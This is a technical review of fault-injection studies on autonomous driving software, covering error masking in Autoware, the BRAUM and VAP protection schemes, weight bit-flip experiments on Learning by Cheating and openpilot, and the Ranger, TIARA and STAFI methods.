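The team first ran the scenario 5,000 times without faults to learn the normal range of each node's output. They counted a node as corrupted if its output fell outside this range by more than three times the mean value.

After each injection, the analysis started with the final command. If that command was corrupted, the error had got through. If it was clean, the analysis worked backward from the final node, through the nodes that fed it, to the place of injection. The first clean node after the last corrupted one had masked the error. The team then added monitoring code to this node, repeated the injection to find the statement where the error disappeared, and read the code to see why.

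This gives each node an error propagation rate (EPR):

EPR = injections into the node that corrupt the actuator command / all injections into the node

| Node | Task | EPR |
|---|---|---|
| Two lidar filters | Remove ground points and thin out the rest | 0% |
| Seven perception nodes | Detect, track, fuse and predict objects, and map obstacles | 0% |
| ndt_matching | Locates the car by matching lidar points to a map | 23.4% |
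| pure_pursuit | Steers towards a point ahead on the path | 17.8% |
| lane_rule | Applies traffic rules to the planned lane | 26.9% |
| velocity_set | Sets the speed along the path | 36.3% |
| twist_filter | Smooths the speed and steering commands | 69.2% |
| twist_gate | Passes the chosen commands to the car | 80.6% |
| decision_maker | Decides whether to drive, wait or stop | 100% |

Errors that arise later in the chain tend to matter more, but there are exceptions. Four of the ten planning and control nodes, none of them in the table, let through less than 1% of errors. One of the four is astar_avoid, which plans paths around obstacles. So a node's place in the chain is a poor guide to how much protection it needs.

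The rates also depend on what the team injected. Nothing after twist_gate could mask an error, yet 19.4% of the injections there had no effect. Some errors were presumably too small to count, and some flipped bits probably never affected the output. The published rates are also slightly inconsistent. The rate for twist_gate is 80.6% in one place and 82.1% in another, and the rate for astar_avoid is 0% in a table but higher in a graph. *Improving Fault Tolerance of Computing Systems for Autonomous Machines*, Gan's dissertation (2023), reports the same experiment, so it does not independently confirm the results.

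### How Autoware masks errors

The twist_filter node uses a low-pass filter, which weakens sudden changes. A simple filter of this kind computes

yₜ = (1 − a) yₜ₋₁ + a xₜ

where xₜ is the new command, yₜ is the filter's output and a is a weight between 0 and 1. A one-frame error in x is multiplied by a before it appears in y. In one recorded case, the filter in Autoware reduced an error from 62.1% to 35.4%, which would correspond to a weight of about 0.57.

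Errors that changed the value by up to 10% reached the actuators in 59.7% of cases. The rate was 67.0% for errors of up to 20%, and all larger errors reached the actuators. The node's overall rate is 69.2%, so fewer than a quarter of the injected errors can have been larger than 20%. If the errors had been mostly large, the same filter would have let nearly all of them through.

Integration over a short time step has a similar effect. A localization program can compute the car's new position by adding velocity times elapsed time to the old position. A velocity error of 10 metres per second that lasts for one 0.1-second step puts the position off by only 1 metre. If it lasts 5 seconds, the position error grows to 50 metres unless another measurement corrects it, so integration only helps against brief errors. Gan and colleagues explain it using ndt_matching, but the 17.8% they give as its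 result is the rate for pure_pursuit.

Lidar data contain so many points that a few wrong ones hardly matter. The first filter removes points on the road surface and passes on between 1,682 and 4,019 points per scan. The second thins out the point cloud and passes on between 915 and 1,349. The team moved up to 80 of these points at a time, and the actuator commands never changed. Eighty points arranged by an attacker in the shape of a car would be a harder test.

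Sensor fusion protects the perception nodes, and it happens twice. First, a fusion node compares camera boxes with lidar boxes. If two boxes match in class, position and size, it keeps the camera's. It discards unmatched camera boxes but keeps unmatched lidar boxes. Later, another node combines the resulting boxes with the filtered lidar points in an obstacle map, which marks a place as occupied if either source does. So if both detectors miss a parked car, its lidar points still put it on the map.

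This design protects better against missing obstacles than against false ones. By the team's description, the fusion node would keep a false lidar box, and the map can add obstacles but can't remove them. Yet none of the false lidar boxes corrupted a command. Fusion alone cannot explain this, so the scenario or the threshold for a corrupted command must have contributed. Lidar points also contain little information about an object's class, so they can't correct the camera's misreading of a stop sign.

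Finally, a program may not use the wrong value at all. Autoware's decision_maker tracks the state of the drive, and while the car is waiting for the driver to engage the system, errors in the signals for driving off or stopping have no effect. In velocity_set, an if-statement lets the program compute a stopping point from the car's position, speed and surrounding lidar points only when certain conditions hold. These conditions depend on the detection range and information about pedestrian crossings. They were never met in the test runs, so the node masked errors in position and speed.

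This kind of masking is therefore likely to disappear when the car approaches a crossing, where a wrong position could do the most harm. The critical faults DriveFI found in Apollo were similarly concentrated in a few scenes, most of which involved a pedestrian.

### One error on its way to the throttle

In an invented example of how these mechanisms combine, a car is driving at a steady 5 metres per second when a bit flip in velocity_set changes the target speed to 10 for a single frame.

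1. The pure_pursuit node reads the path and requests 10 metres per second.
2. The twist_filter node, with a weight of 0.6, computes 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.
3. The twist_gate node passes on 8 unchanged, and the throttle opens.
4. In the next frame the target is 5 again, but the filter still remembers the 8 and computes 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2. After that come about 5.5 and 5.2.

The filter has reduced the error but spread it over several frames. If the normal range is narrow enough for 8 to count as corrupted, this injection adds to velocity_set's propagation rate. The car would barely speed up in so short a time.

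Now suppose that the flip occurs in pose_relay, which passes the car's position to velocity_set, and that no crossing is near. Because velocity_set doesn't use the position, its output stays at 5. The backward analysis finds clean outputs from twist_gate to velocity_set and a corrupted one at pose_relay, so it identifies velocity_set as the node that masked the error.

### A tolerance level for each node

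Gan and colleagues turned these observations into a rule for deciding where protection is unnecessary. They distinguish no masking (NM), attenuation (A), which weakens an error, and unconditional masking (UM), which removes it, and rank them by strength:

NM < A < UM

Conditional masking counts as UM when the condition for it holds and as NM otherwise.

A node's Fault Tolerance Level (FTL) describes what happens to its errors on the way to the actuators. An error on a single path passes through every node along it, so the strongest masking on the path determines the outcome. If there are several paths, the error can take all of them, and the weakest path determines the outcome. With m(M) for the masking in node M, the level of node N is

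FTL(N) = min over all paths P from N to the actuators of [max over all nodes M on P of m(M)]

Suppose a node's output takes two paths, one through a sensor fusion step (UM) and the other only through a smoothing filter (A). The node's level is then A, because the second path would let a weakened error through. The program calculates all the levels in one backward pass through the graph, starting at the actuators. It must repeat this pass for every frame, because 11 of the 23 nodes have levels that depend on conditions later in the chain.

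The published levels do not quite follow this rule. The twist_filter node has level A, although the only node after it, twist_gate, masks no errors. The filter can weaken errors in the values it receives, but not errors that arise in its own output.

### Protecting only the vulnerable nodes

The protection consists of two checks. For each value, the program keeps the mean and standard deviation of the last ten frames. The first check reruns a node if its output lies more than N standard deviations from the mean. This corrects most transient hardware errors, but code with a bug will usually produce the same wrong output again. The second check therefore replaces outliers in the inputs with more typical values.

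BRAUM applies both checks to nodes with level NM, and raises the threshold for level A to avoid unnecessary repeats. It does not check nodes with level UM. If a node's level depends on a condition the program hasn't evaluated yet, BRAUM assumes the outcome will be the same as in the previous frame. For velocity_set, this prediction was wrong 2.7% of the time. After a wrong prediction, the program repeats the affected part of the frame before any command reaches the car.

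The team tested the protection on four nodes. It reduced the propagation rate from 80.6% to 8.3% for twist_gate, from 69.2% to 8.8% for twist_filter and from 36.3% to 7.6% for velocity_set. The fourth node, the lidar detector, had a rate of 0% without any checks. Gan and colleagues report an overall reduction of 90.1%, but it is unclear how they calculated this. The reductions for the three vulnerable nodes are about 90%, 87% and 79%, and their combined rate fell by about 87%.

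BRAUM's reported overhead is 47.2% lower than that of a system that always checks outputs and repeats suspicious computations, and 55% lower than that of a system that always runs both checks. BRAUM still slows twist_gate by 50.1% and twist_filter by 43.3%, but each normally takes less than 0.6 milliseconds. Part of the saving comes from leaving the lidar detector unprotected, which is safe only if errors there are harmless.

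False alarms are a more serious problem. In twist_gate, 97.3% of the remaining failures occurred because an input had changed suddenly for a good reason and BRAUM replaced it with a recent average. Emergency braking is one such change. If the target speed has been close to 8 metres per second for ten frames and the planner commands a stop for a child, BRAUM could set the target back to about 8. A lower propagation rate does not necessarily make the car safer if some of the remaining errors are suppressed braking commands.

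### Matching the type of protection to the node

Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024) took the idea further in *VAP*, short for vulnerability-adaptive protection. They considered only bit flips in processors and assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory. Perception and localization take 127 of the 164 milliseconds that Autoware needs to respond to a new event. Running them twice would take a lot of extra computation, so the team protected them with outlier checks in software. Planning and control take only 37 milliseconds, so two sets of hardware run these programs in parallel. If there is an error, the affected node starts again from stored messages before it sends anything on.

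| Protection | Response time | Extra computing energy | EPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 ms | none | 46.5% |
| Outlier checks everywhere | 245 ms | 33.14% | 24.2% |
| Running everything twice | 347 ms | 75.24% | 11.7% |
| Three computers that vote | 164 ms | 170.29% | 0% |
| Saving and restoring the whole state | 610 ms | 91.52% | 0% |
| VAP | 173 ms | 4.09% | 0% |

Response time matters because the car keeps moving while it computes. The test vehicle drove at 5.6 metres per second, so VAP's extra 9 milliseconds added 0.05 metres to the distance it needed to avoid an obstacle. Saving and restoring the whole state added more than 2.5 metres. At 30 metres per second, that delay would add about 13 metres.

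Checking for outliers everywhere was slow mainly because false alarms in planning triggered repeated computations, which raised the planning time from 35 to 106 milliseconds. VAP avoids these false alarms by comparing the results of two copies of the same computation, which should agree even when the car has to brake suddenly. This is an improvement on BRAUM. Results were similar for a simulated drone, where VAP reduced mission failures from 12.2% to 0% and raised the response time from 871 to 897 milliseconds.

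The 46.5% baseline equals the plain average of BRAUM's rates for the four nodes in its protection test. The average over all 23 nodes would be only about 16%. If the baseline does come from those four nodes, it overstates how often an error in a randomly chosen node would get through, and it also includes bugs and attacks, which VAP does not cover.

Two copies of a program with the same bug or the same manipulated input will give the same wrong answer. This probably explains why, in BRAUM's mixed test, a pair of processor cores running in step left a propagation rate of 35.2%, compared with 7.9% for BRAUM. Wan and colleagues say their 0% can satisfy ASIL-D, the strictest level in the car industry's functional safety standard. But that standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop and verify a system, and an injection test can't show that those requirements were met.

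### What 0% for perception means

Both schemes protect perception more lightly because errors there seemed harmless. If the team spread its injections evenly, each node received about 620, and finding no harmful errors in 620 trials puts the true rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the errors and scenario the team tested.

The hardware injections probably missed much of the computation in perception, because the tool flipped bits in the main processor's registers, while object detectors usually run on the GPU. Yuan and Kurdahi use a separate tool to flip bits in GPU registers as well, in closed-loop tests.

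The injected errors were also brief. If a detector loses a pedestrian in one frame, the tracker can carry her position forward until the detector finds her again. Dirt on a lens can hide her for much longer. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a newer toolkit that therefore schedules sensor faults as bursts of consecutive frames, with four levels of severity for most faults. Sustained attacks on perception have caused collisions in other driving systems.

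The threshold of three times the mean can miss serious errors. Suppose the speed command normally lies between 4 and 6 metres per second, with a mean of 5. Taken literally, the rule would count a command as corrupted only above 21 or below −11, so a command of 12 would count as normal. For steering on a straight road, the mean is close to zero, so the same rule is very strict. The team can't have applied the rule literally to every signal, since errors of under 10% in twist_filter often counted as corrupted. Without knowing how they applied it, we can't tell how large a perception error had to be to count.

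Even a stricter threshold could miss a failure to brake. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian and continues at 5 metres per second, the speed command is wrong at that moment but well within the normal range for the whole drive. Comparing the command with the one from the golden run at the same point in the drive would catch this error.

Gan and colleagues call their analysis conservative because later commands can correct a corrupted one. This is a fair point about the high rates in planning and control, but the 0% for perception could still be too low, because a steering error below the threshold could carry the car out of its lane if it lasted several seconds.

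In their 2022 drone experiments, Wan and colleagues also found perception more resilient than planning and control. But in Apollo, wrong obstacle classes after sensor fusion made up 15% of the critical faults that DriveFI selected. BRAUM's result is good evidence that Autoware tolerates brief, random perception errors in ordinary driving, but weak evidence for leaving perception unprotected near a pedestrian.

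### Emulated and real attacks

BRAUM's attacks were random changes to a node's output, and real attacks can be weaker or stronger. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured the difference by printing full-size stop signs with patterns from published attacks and filming them from 45 to 4 metres away. They recorded how often four object detectors found the signs at each distance, then reproduced these detection rates in a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller.

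The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2% against its detector. Yet the car never ran a stop sign under this attack in ten runs at each of three speeds, from 25 to 35 miles per hour, or under any of the other attacks. This was mostly because the detector could still find the sign while the car had room to brake. In one case it found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and a car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake. The tracker had registered the sign by the time the car had to brake.

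The 71.2% is misleading because this detector missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, averaged over the same distances, and never found it from more than 20 metres away. The attack added only about five percentage points.

These results support BRAUM's broader finding that many perception errors never affect the car's behaviour. But when Wang and colleagues designed attacks with the whole driving system in mind, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by about 70%. Such attacks concentrate on the distances where the car has to react, which a random change to a single message does not reproduce.

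Imitating an attack more closely requires realistic values for the error's size, timing and duration. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes an injection tool that sets all three and takes the size from attacks other researchers have demonstrated. To imitate a manipulated patch on the road, for example, it changes the predicted lane curvature by 3% when the car drives over the patch. BRAUM's position errors are far larger, at up to 300 metres, but they do not depend on what the car is doing, so its attack results are closer to a test of random output errors than to an estimate of what a capable attacker could achieve.

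## Which network weights matter in Learning by Cheating and openpilot

The bit flips that Gan and colleagues injected probably missed most of the arithmetic inside Autoware's neural networks. In a 2024 study, Schmedding and colleagues damaged the networks of two camera-based driving systems directly, one stored weight at a time, and then let the car drive in CARLA. A weight is one of the millions of numbers that a network learns during training and uses to multiply its inputs. There were too many to test them all, so the team used a score from research on making networks smaller to choose which weights to test.

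They call the faults transient, but they altered the weight in the model file before each run, so in effect the faults were persistent.

### The two systems

Learning by Cheating (LBC) is a research model from 2020 that drives without a human supervisor. The "cheating" refers to its training, in which a network with access to the simulator's true map taught a second network that had only camera images. The second network receives one forward-facing image, the car's speed and a command to follow the lane, turn left, turn right or go straight. It has 36 convolution layers that extract patterns from the image, followed by three layers that enlarge the result and four branches, one for each command. The branch for the current command outputs five waypoints, and PID controllers steer the car along them.

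The second system, openpilot, is driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai for more than 250 car models. It steers and controls the speed while a human driver supervises. Its network, Supercombo, takes two images, a record of earlier frames and a few other inputs, such as which side of the road traffic drives on. It has fifteen outputs, including a planned path, lane lines, road edges and the position of the vehicle ahead. Planning programs and a PID controller turn these into commands. Schmedding and colleagues do not name the version they tested, but it is now more than two years old.

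LBC's branches can mask faults. Damage to the left-turn branch has no effect until the car turns left. In one run with such a fault, four of the five waypoints were correct and one was clearly wrong. The controller fitted a curve to all five, and the car turned too wide and hit a wall. Supercombo has no such branches and runs all its layers for every frame.

### A score for each weight

During training, a number called the loss, L, measures how wrong a network's outputs are. The gradient g of a weight w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. For a small change Δ in the weight, the loss changes by about g × Δ. Removing the weight means setting it to zero, so Δ = −w and the loss changes by about −gw. The score is the square of this estimate:

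I = (g × w)²

Squaring the estimate gives a weight the same score whether removing it would raise or lower the loss. The method is called the Taylor criterion because the estimate keeps only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. It was designed for pruning, which means deleting the weights a network needs least. Schmedding and colleagues did the reverse and damaged the weights with the highest scores.

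In an invented example, weight A is 0.5 and has a gradient of 0.2, so removing it would change the loss by about 0.1, and its score is 0.01. Weight B is only 0.02 but has a gradient of 3, so removing it would change the loss by about 0.06, and its score is 0.0036, which ranks it below A.

But a bit flip rarely sets a weight to zero. A 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 bits for its digits. Suppose a particle flips the exponent bit with place value 4, which multiplies or divides the number by 2⁴, or 16. In A this bit is 1, so the flip reduces the weight from 0.5 to about 0.03 and changes the loss by about 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.09. In B the bit is 0, so the flip raises the weight from 0.02 to 0.32 and changes the loss by about 3 × 0.30 = 0.9, nearly ten times as much as in A, even though B ranks lower.

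Flipping the highest exponent bit can change a weight even more. This bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, and flipping it in B would change the weight from 0.02 to about 7 × 10³⁶. The slope of the loss at 0.02 does not predict the loss at such a large value. A weight of exactly zero has a score of zero, yet the same flip turns it into 2. The score therefore estimates how much the network relies on a weight, which is only loosely related to the harm a flip can do.

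Schmedding and colleagues calculated the gradients from recordings of real drives, but LBC learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, where the test runs also took place. Simulated images might have produced a different ranking. In their ranking, important weights appeared in all parts of both networks, but the few with the highest scores were mostly in the early layers.

### The size of the search

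LBC has about 21.3 million weights, and Supercombo has about 5.8 million in its convolution layers. Most of the experiments flip two bits of one weight, and the paper lists 21.1 billion possible faults of this kind for LBC and 5.8 billion for Supercombo. These totals are twice the correct size because they count each pair of bits once in each order, which gives 32 × 31 = 992 pairs per weight instead of 496. The correct totals are about 10.5 billion and 2.9 billion. Testing every fault would still be impractical, since 2.9 billion runs at one minute each would take about 5,500 years.

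The team chose double flips because error-correcting memory can detect them but not correct them. When such memory detects a double flip, the program stops, as Schmedding, Yang and colleagues explain in *Aspis* (2024), a paper on protecting network weights. In the driving experiments, the program kept running with the wrong weight, as it would on a computer without error correction. This makes the results harder to apply to a car with error-correcting memory, where the danger from a double flip would be the sudden loss of the driving program, which the experiments did not simulate. Triple flips can escape detection, and the team found that they also caused many hazards in LBC.

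### Hazards and accidents

Schmedding and colleagues based their definitions of an unsafe outcome on STPA:

- **H1:** the car is too close to the vehicle ahead. The gap divided by the car's speed is no more than a set safe time, and the car is the faster of the two.
- **H2:** the car is out of its lane by more than a set distance, for example 0.1 metres, while travelling above a set speed.
- **A1:** the car hits the vehicle ahead.
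- **A2:** the car hits a roadside object or a vehicle in the next lane.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a slower vehicle, has a time gap of 1.5 seconds, which would be an H1 hazard if the safe time were 2 seconds. Touching a lane line alone does not count as a hazard, because openpilot crossed one in 10% of its golden runs.

For each system, the team injected double flips at 1,000 random places, then in the 500 highest-scoring weights, and then in the top 50. All runs in the main comparison used a curved road in cloudy weather, with the same starting position and speed. LBC had no vehicle ahead of it, so H1 and A1 could not occur.

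| System and damaged weights | H1 | H2 | Any hazard | Accident | Control returned to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC, random | – | 5.9% | 5.9% | 5.9% | – |
| LBC, top 500 | – | 12% | 12% | 12% | – |
| LBC, top 50 | – | 14% | 14% | 14% | – |
| openpilot, random | 2.0% | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| openpilot, top 500 | 3.3% | 8.8% | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| openpilot, top 50 | 7.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

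No golden run produced a hazard, so the hazard rates also estimate the sensitivity S on this road. Choosing weights by score raised S from 0.059 to 0.14 in LBC and from 0.026 to 0.227 in openpilot.

The margin of error is clear only for the random injections, where it is three percentage points or less. In openpilot, the team reports an accident rate of 0.2% for A2 in the top 500 weights and for A1 in the top 50, and measuring a rate that low takes several hundred runs. They must therefore have tested each of the top 50 weights several times in openpilot, presumably with different pairs of bits, but they do not give the number of runs. If they tested each weight only once in LBC, the 14% would be seven crashes in 50 runs, and the true rate could be from about 7% to 26%.

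### Why random flips crash LBC so often

Every hazard in LBC began one to two seconds into the run and ended in a crash. LBC has no alerts or safety checks that could have stopped the car.

The random crash rate of 5.9% is surprisingly high for a network with 21 million weights. The highest exponent bit may explain much of it. A random pair out of 32 bits includes any particular bit 6.25% of the time, so we would expect a crash rate close to 5.9% if flipping the highest exponent bit nearly always caused a crash and most other flips were harmless, whichever weight they hit. This is only a guess, because Schmedding and colleagues do not break down the random runs by bit.

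A separate experiment on LBC's top 500 weights fits the guess. Single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards, followed by triple flips, double flips and single flips in the digits. If the flipped bits were chosen at random, a triple flip would hit the exponent 59% of the time and a double flip 44%, so the hazard ranking matches the chances of hitting the exponent. The choice of bit seems to matter at least as much as the choice of weight, and later work on openpilot searches for dangerous bits directly.

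The highest-scoring weights would also cause few of the crashes that result from accidental faults. Flips in the top 500 LBC weights crash the car in 12% of cases, which is equivalent to 60 weights that always cause a crash. Across the whole network, the rate is 5.9%, equivalent to about 1.25 million such weights. If a flip is equally likely in every weight, only about one accidental crash in 21,000 would therefore come from the top 500.

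*Aspis* uses the same score to choose which weights to protect with redundant data. Such a scheme would have to cover a large share of the network to prevent most accidental crashes. If the guess about exponents is right, protecting a few bits of every weight would prevent more crashes than fully protecting a few weights. The ranking is more relevant to attackers, who can target particular weights.

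### What happens after openpilot alerts the driver

In openpilot, choosing weights by score changed the kind of hazard as well as the number. Random faults mostly made the car follow too closely, while faults in the 50 highest-scoring weights mostly took it out of its lane. Random faults typically caused hazards 5 to 10 seconds into the run, but faults in high-scoring weights caused none before 15 seconds, so a ten-second test would have missed them all.

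Despite the many hazards, accidents stayed at or below 0.5%. Schmedding and colleagues credit this to openpilot's safety checks, which alert the driver and hand back control when they detect a problem. The most common alert, issued when the planning program could find no feasible path or speed, occurred in 19.8% of runs with random faults but only 4.0% of runs with faults in the top 50 weights. This is probably because damage to an important weight more often produces a path that is wrong but still drivable, which this kind of check cannot detect.

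The accident rate is low partly because the team treats the return of control to the driver as a successful rescue. They describe no model of how quickly the driver reacts or what the driver does next. At 20 metres per second, a driver who needs 1.75 seconds to perceive the danger covers 35 metres before starting to respond, which could be too late on a curve. If one takeover in ten had ended in a crash, the accident rate for random faults would have been more than 2% instead of 0.1%.

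Takeovers also can't fully explain why so few hazards led to accidents. With faults in the top 50 weights, 22.7% of runs had a hazard, and openpilot returned control in 18.3%. Even if every takeover happened in a run with a hazard, 4.4% of runs would still have had a hazard and no takeover, but only 0.5% had an accident. Some hazards must have been mild, or there was nothing nearby to hit. For example, a car 0.1 metres over the line on an empty road counts as H2 but is in little immediate danger.

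The alert figures published for the top 50 weights also leave more than half of the driver takeovers unexplained. The driver took over in 18.3% of runs, but the three types of alert together account for at most 8.3% of runs. The hazard rates are better evidence about openpilot's sensitivity than the accident rates, because they depend less on what the driver is supposed to do.

### Limiting the values inside LBC

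LBC has no driver to alert, so the team tried to protect it with Ranger, a method that limits activations (the values that one layer passes to the next). Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, run a fault-free network on a sample of its training data and record the largest and smallest activations at selected layers. When the network is in use, Ranger resets any activation outside this range to the nearest limit.

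Suppose a layer has never produced a value above 10 in fault-free operation, and a fault turns a 2 into 1,026. Ranger reduces it to 10, which is still wrong, but the next layers combine it with many correct values, so the final output may hardly change. In an example from the paper, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58 degrees to −46.47, and with Ranger the network produced 156.91.

Chen and colleagues tested the checks on eight networks. In six image classifiers, the share of injected faults that caused a wrong answer fell from 14.92% to 0.44% on average. In a steering network from comma.ai, the share that caused a large steering error fell from 24.98% to 0.49%. In Nvidia's Dave, another steering network, that share fell less, from 20.42% to 7.35%. The checks added about 0.5% to the computation and did not reduce any network's accuracy.

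These tests simulated brief faults in the processor's arithmetic and assumed that the memory was protected. A damaged weight in LBC is a harder case because it distorts the activations in every frame. Schmedding and colleagues set the limits from fault-free runs in cloudy weather and then damaged the top 500 weights on three types of road. Ranger reduced the harm on all three road types and in every weather condition they tried, with large improvements in cloudy weather. However, limits learned in one kind of weather could cut off unusual but correct values in another.

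To see where Ranger works, they picked four damaged versions of LBC, each with a fault in a different layer.

| Layer with the fault | Accidents without Ranger | Accidents with Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% |

Layers 37 and 38 are near the end of the network, so few later layers remain to dilute the error. Suppose a value in one of the last layers largely determines a waypoint's sideways position and normally ranges from −4 to 4 metres. If a fault changes it from the correct value of 0 to 1,000, Ranger cuts it to 4, which is within the normal range but still aims the car 4 metres off course. Chen and colleagues had already found that limiting the last layer of a network does not help. They suggested duplicating its computation, which adds little computation because the layer is small.

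Protecting a network with Ranger can change which parts are critical. The faults in layers 10 and 30 were at least as dangerous as the faults in later layers when the network was unprotected, but only the later ones still caused crashes with Ranger. The highest-scoring weights are mostly in the early layers, where Ranger seems to work best, so a search on the protected network would need a new ranking. Four damaged networks are too few to show how often Ranger fails in each layer.

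### Testing every weight on still images first

*Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems* (Hegde, Selvaraj et al., 2026) selects faults by testing them instead of estimating their effect from gradients. Its method, TIARA, first injects a fault into every weight while the network processes a few still images. It then repeats only the worst faults in a closed-loop simulation, which takes much longer per fault.

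They tested YOLOP, a perception network with 7.94 million weights that detects objects, drivable road surface and lane lines. A simple controller used the lane lines to keep the car centred at 12 kilometres per hour. The nine scenarios were a straight road, a winding road and a road where another car changes lanes in front, each by day, at night and in rain. For each scenario, they flipped one bit in every weight and measured how far each flip moved the calculated lane centre in three images. They then tested the 1,000 worst faults in 23-second drives.

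On the still images, faults in layers 15 to 33 never moved the lane centre. Many of these layers detect objects or the drivable area and have no role in lane keeping. A fault in them could still make the network miss a pedestrian, and this test would not detect that error.

In the closed-loop drives, the controller compensated for most errors from the early layers, and the most harmful faults were in the final ones. Few faults pushed the car out of its lane. Hegde and colleagues counted two by day, three at night and nine in rain. They put the share of critical faults at 0.2% to 0.9%, which matches these counts divided by 1,000. If each count covers all three roads, as their table suggests, the divisor should be 3,000 and the range about 0.07% to 0.3%. Either way, the percentage is a share of the worst faults from the first step, although the paper's conclusion presents it as a share of all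 possible faults.

The low speed of 12 kilometres per hour, or 3.3 metres per second, must have helped the controller, and Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. They also tested an emergency lane-keeping function at 60 kilometres per hour, where two of the selected faults led to a lane departure. Faults that had moved the lane centre only slightly on the still images caused no lane departures.

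Faults in late layers caused most of the harm in TIARA's drives, whereas faults in both early and late layers were harmful in unprotected LBC. The type of bit flip may be one reason. Hegde and colleagues flipped the "most significant bit" of each weight, which in a floating-point number is strictly the sign. Changing a weight from 0.02 to −0.02 is a far smaller error than multiplying it by 2¹²⁸. TIARA's faults may therefore resemble LBC's faults after Ranger has limited them, which are also most dangerous in the late layers. This explanation is tentative because the two networks and their controllers differ in many other ways.

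### How much TIARA saves

Hegde and colleagues calculate that testing every weight in closed-loop drives would take 264,000 to 288,000 hours of computing, 40 to 43 times as long as TIARA's roughly 6,650 hours. But their table lists one second per fault for TIARA's first step. At that rate, 7.94 million faults would take about 2,200 hours per scenario, three times the 735 hours they report. If one second is correct, testing every weight would take only 13 to 14 times as long as TIARA.

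TIARA was at best slightly better than ordinary random sampling at finding dangerous faults. With 1,692 faults per method, random sampling produced critical steering errors in 55.2% of cases on the winding road by day, and TIARA in 58.9%. On the other two roads the gap was less than 0.1 percentage points. TIARA took 33 hours instead of 56 because it skipped the layers that had shown no effect. But the 33 hours exclude the first step, which takes about 2,200 hours for three scenarios even by the lower estimate. Random sampling therefore takes much less time to estimate how often faults are dangerous. The exhaustive first step is worthwhile mainly for finding the weights and layers where the worst faults occur.

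Finally, the team repeated ten of the faults with the network running on an Nvidia car computer connected to the simulator. As in pure simulation, two of the five high-impact faults caused lane changes and none of the five low-impact ones did. The agreement is encouraging, but ten faults are a small sample.

Both studies damage only one weight at a time, while a single hardware defect can corrupt many. *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026) compared several patterns of damage in YOLOP, mostly using noise instead of bit flips. Damage along a whole row of weights, or scattered like cracks in glass, degraded the outputs much more than damage at a single point, and the lane-line output degraded most. Munir examined only the network's outputs, so it is unknown how often these patterns would make a car leave its lane.

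## Where and when a memory fault is dangerous in openpilot

Schmedding and colleagues chose which openpilot weights to damage, but they picked the bits at random, and each fault was present from the start of the drive. In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also chose the bits and when the fault occurs. Their tool, STAFI, searches for bit flips that push the predicted path in a chosen unsafe direction, and activates the fault when that direction is dangerous. They ran most of their tests on openpilot 0.8.9, already an old release, and a few on 0.10.3.

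### Bits that push the path one way

STAFI starts with the 100 weights that have the highest Taylor scores, which estimate how much the network relies on each weight. The score does not show whether an error would make the car brake or accelerate, so STAFI tests the bits of these weights. It flips one bit, runs openpilot's network, Supercombo, on recordings of real drives, and measures how far the predicted path moves forward (Δx) and to the left (Δy). To find an acceleration fault, it keeps the flip with the largest Δx. It then searches for a second bit in the same way, with the first still flipped.

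Nearly all the selected flips were in sign and exponent bits, so the team searched only the upper 16 of each weight's 32 bits. That leaves 1,600 candidates. Two rounds of search take about 3,200 trials, while testing every possible pair would take about 1.3 million. Searching in rounds can miss two bits that are dangerous only in combination.

STAFI scores faults that affect both acceleration and steering by adding the forward and sideways changes in the path. Suppose one bit flip moves the path 6 metres forward and 0.1 metres left, and another moves it 1 metre forward and 2 metres left. The first scores 6.1 and the second scores 3, although moving 2 metres left would take most cars out of their lane. Giving sideways errors more weight might help the search find more dangerous faults.

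### Moments when the push is dangerous

Zhao and colleagues used STPA to derive three rules for when to activate a fault:

| Driving state | Fault activated | Expected hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The time gap to the vehicle ahead is short (for example, 2.5 seconds or less) and the car is the faster of the two | Acceleration | H1, following too closely |
| The left lane boundary is near and the car is above a set speed | Steering left | H2, leaving the lane |
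| The right lane boundary is near and the car is above a set speed | Steering right | H2, leaving the lane |

Each test drive in CARLA lasted 60 seconds and began with the car travelling at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. That is a time gap of 3.2 seconds, so the first rule does not yet apply. If the vehicle ahead slows to 20 miles per hour and the car keeps its speed, the distance between them shrinks by 6.7 metres every second. After about 1.6 seconds, the distance is 39 metres, a time gap of 2.5 seconds, and STAFI switches to the damaged network.

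The first rule has the same form as the definition of H1, but H1 must require a shorter gap, since none of the golden runs had an H1 hazard.

The team used four situations: a curved lane, a vehicle ahead that slows to 20 miles per hour at an intersection, a vehicle ahead that stops for an obstacle, and a third vehicle that cuts in. They tested five types of fault in each situation and ran each combination 20 times, for a total of 400 runs.

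### The effects of place and time

To separate the effect of which bits were chosen from the effect of when they were activated, the team also activated STAFI's bits at random times and used the context rules with bits chosen by simpler methods. These methods drew two bits from the whole network, or from the 50 or 20 weights with the highest Taylor scores. The accident column below adds forward and side collisions, and no run is counted twice because each stopped at its first accident.

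| Damaged bits | Moment | H1 | H2 | Accident | Mean time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (golden runs) | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | – |
| Whole network | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 13.91 s |
| Taylor top 50 | Random | 0% | 1% | 0% | 17.74 s |
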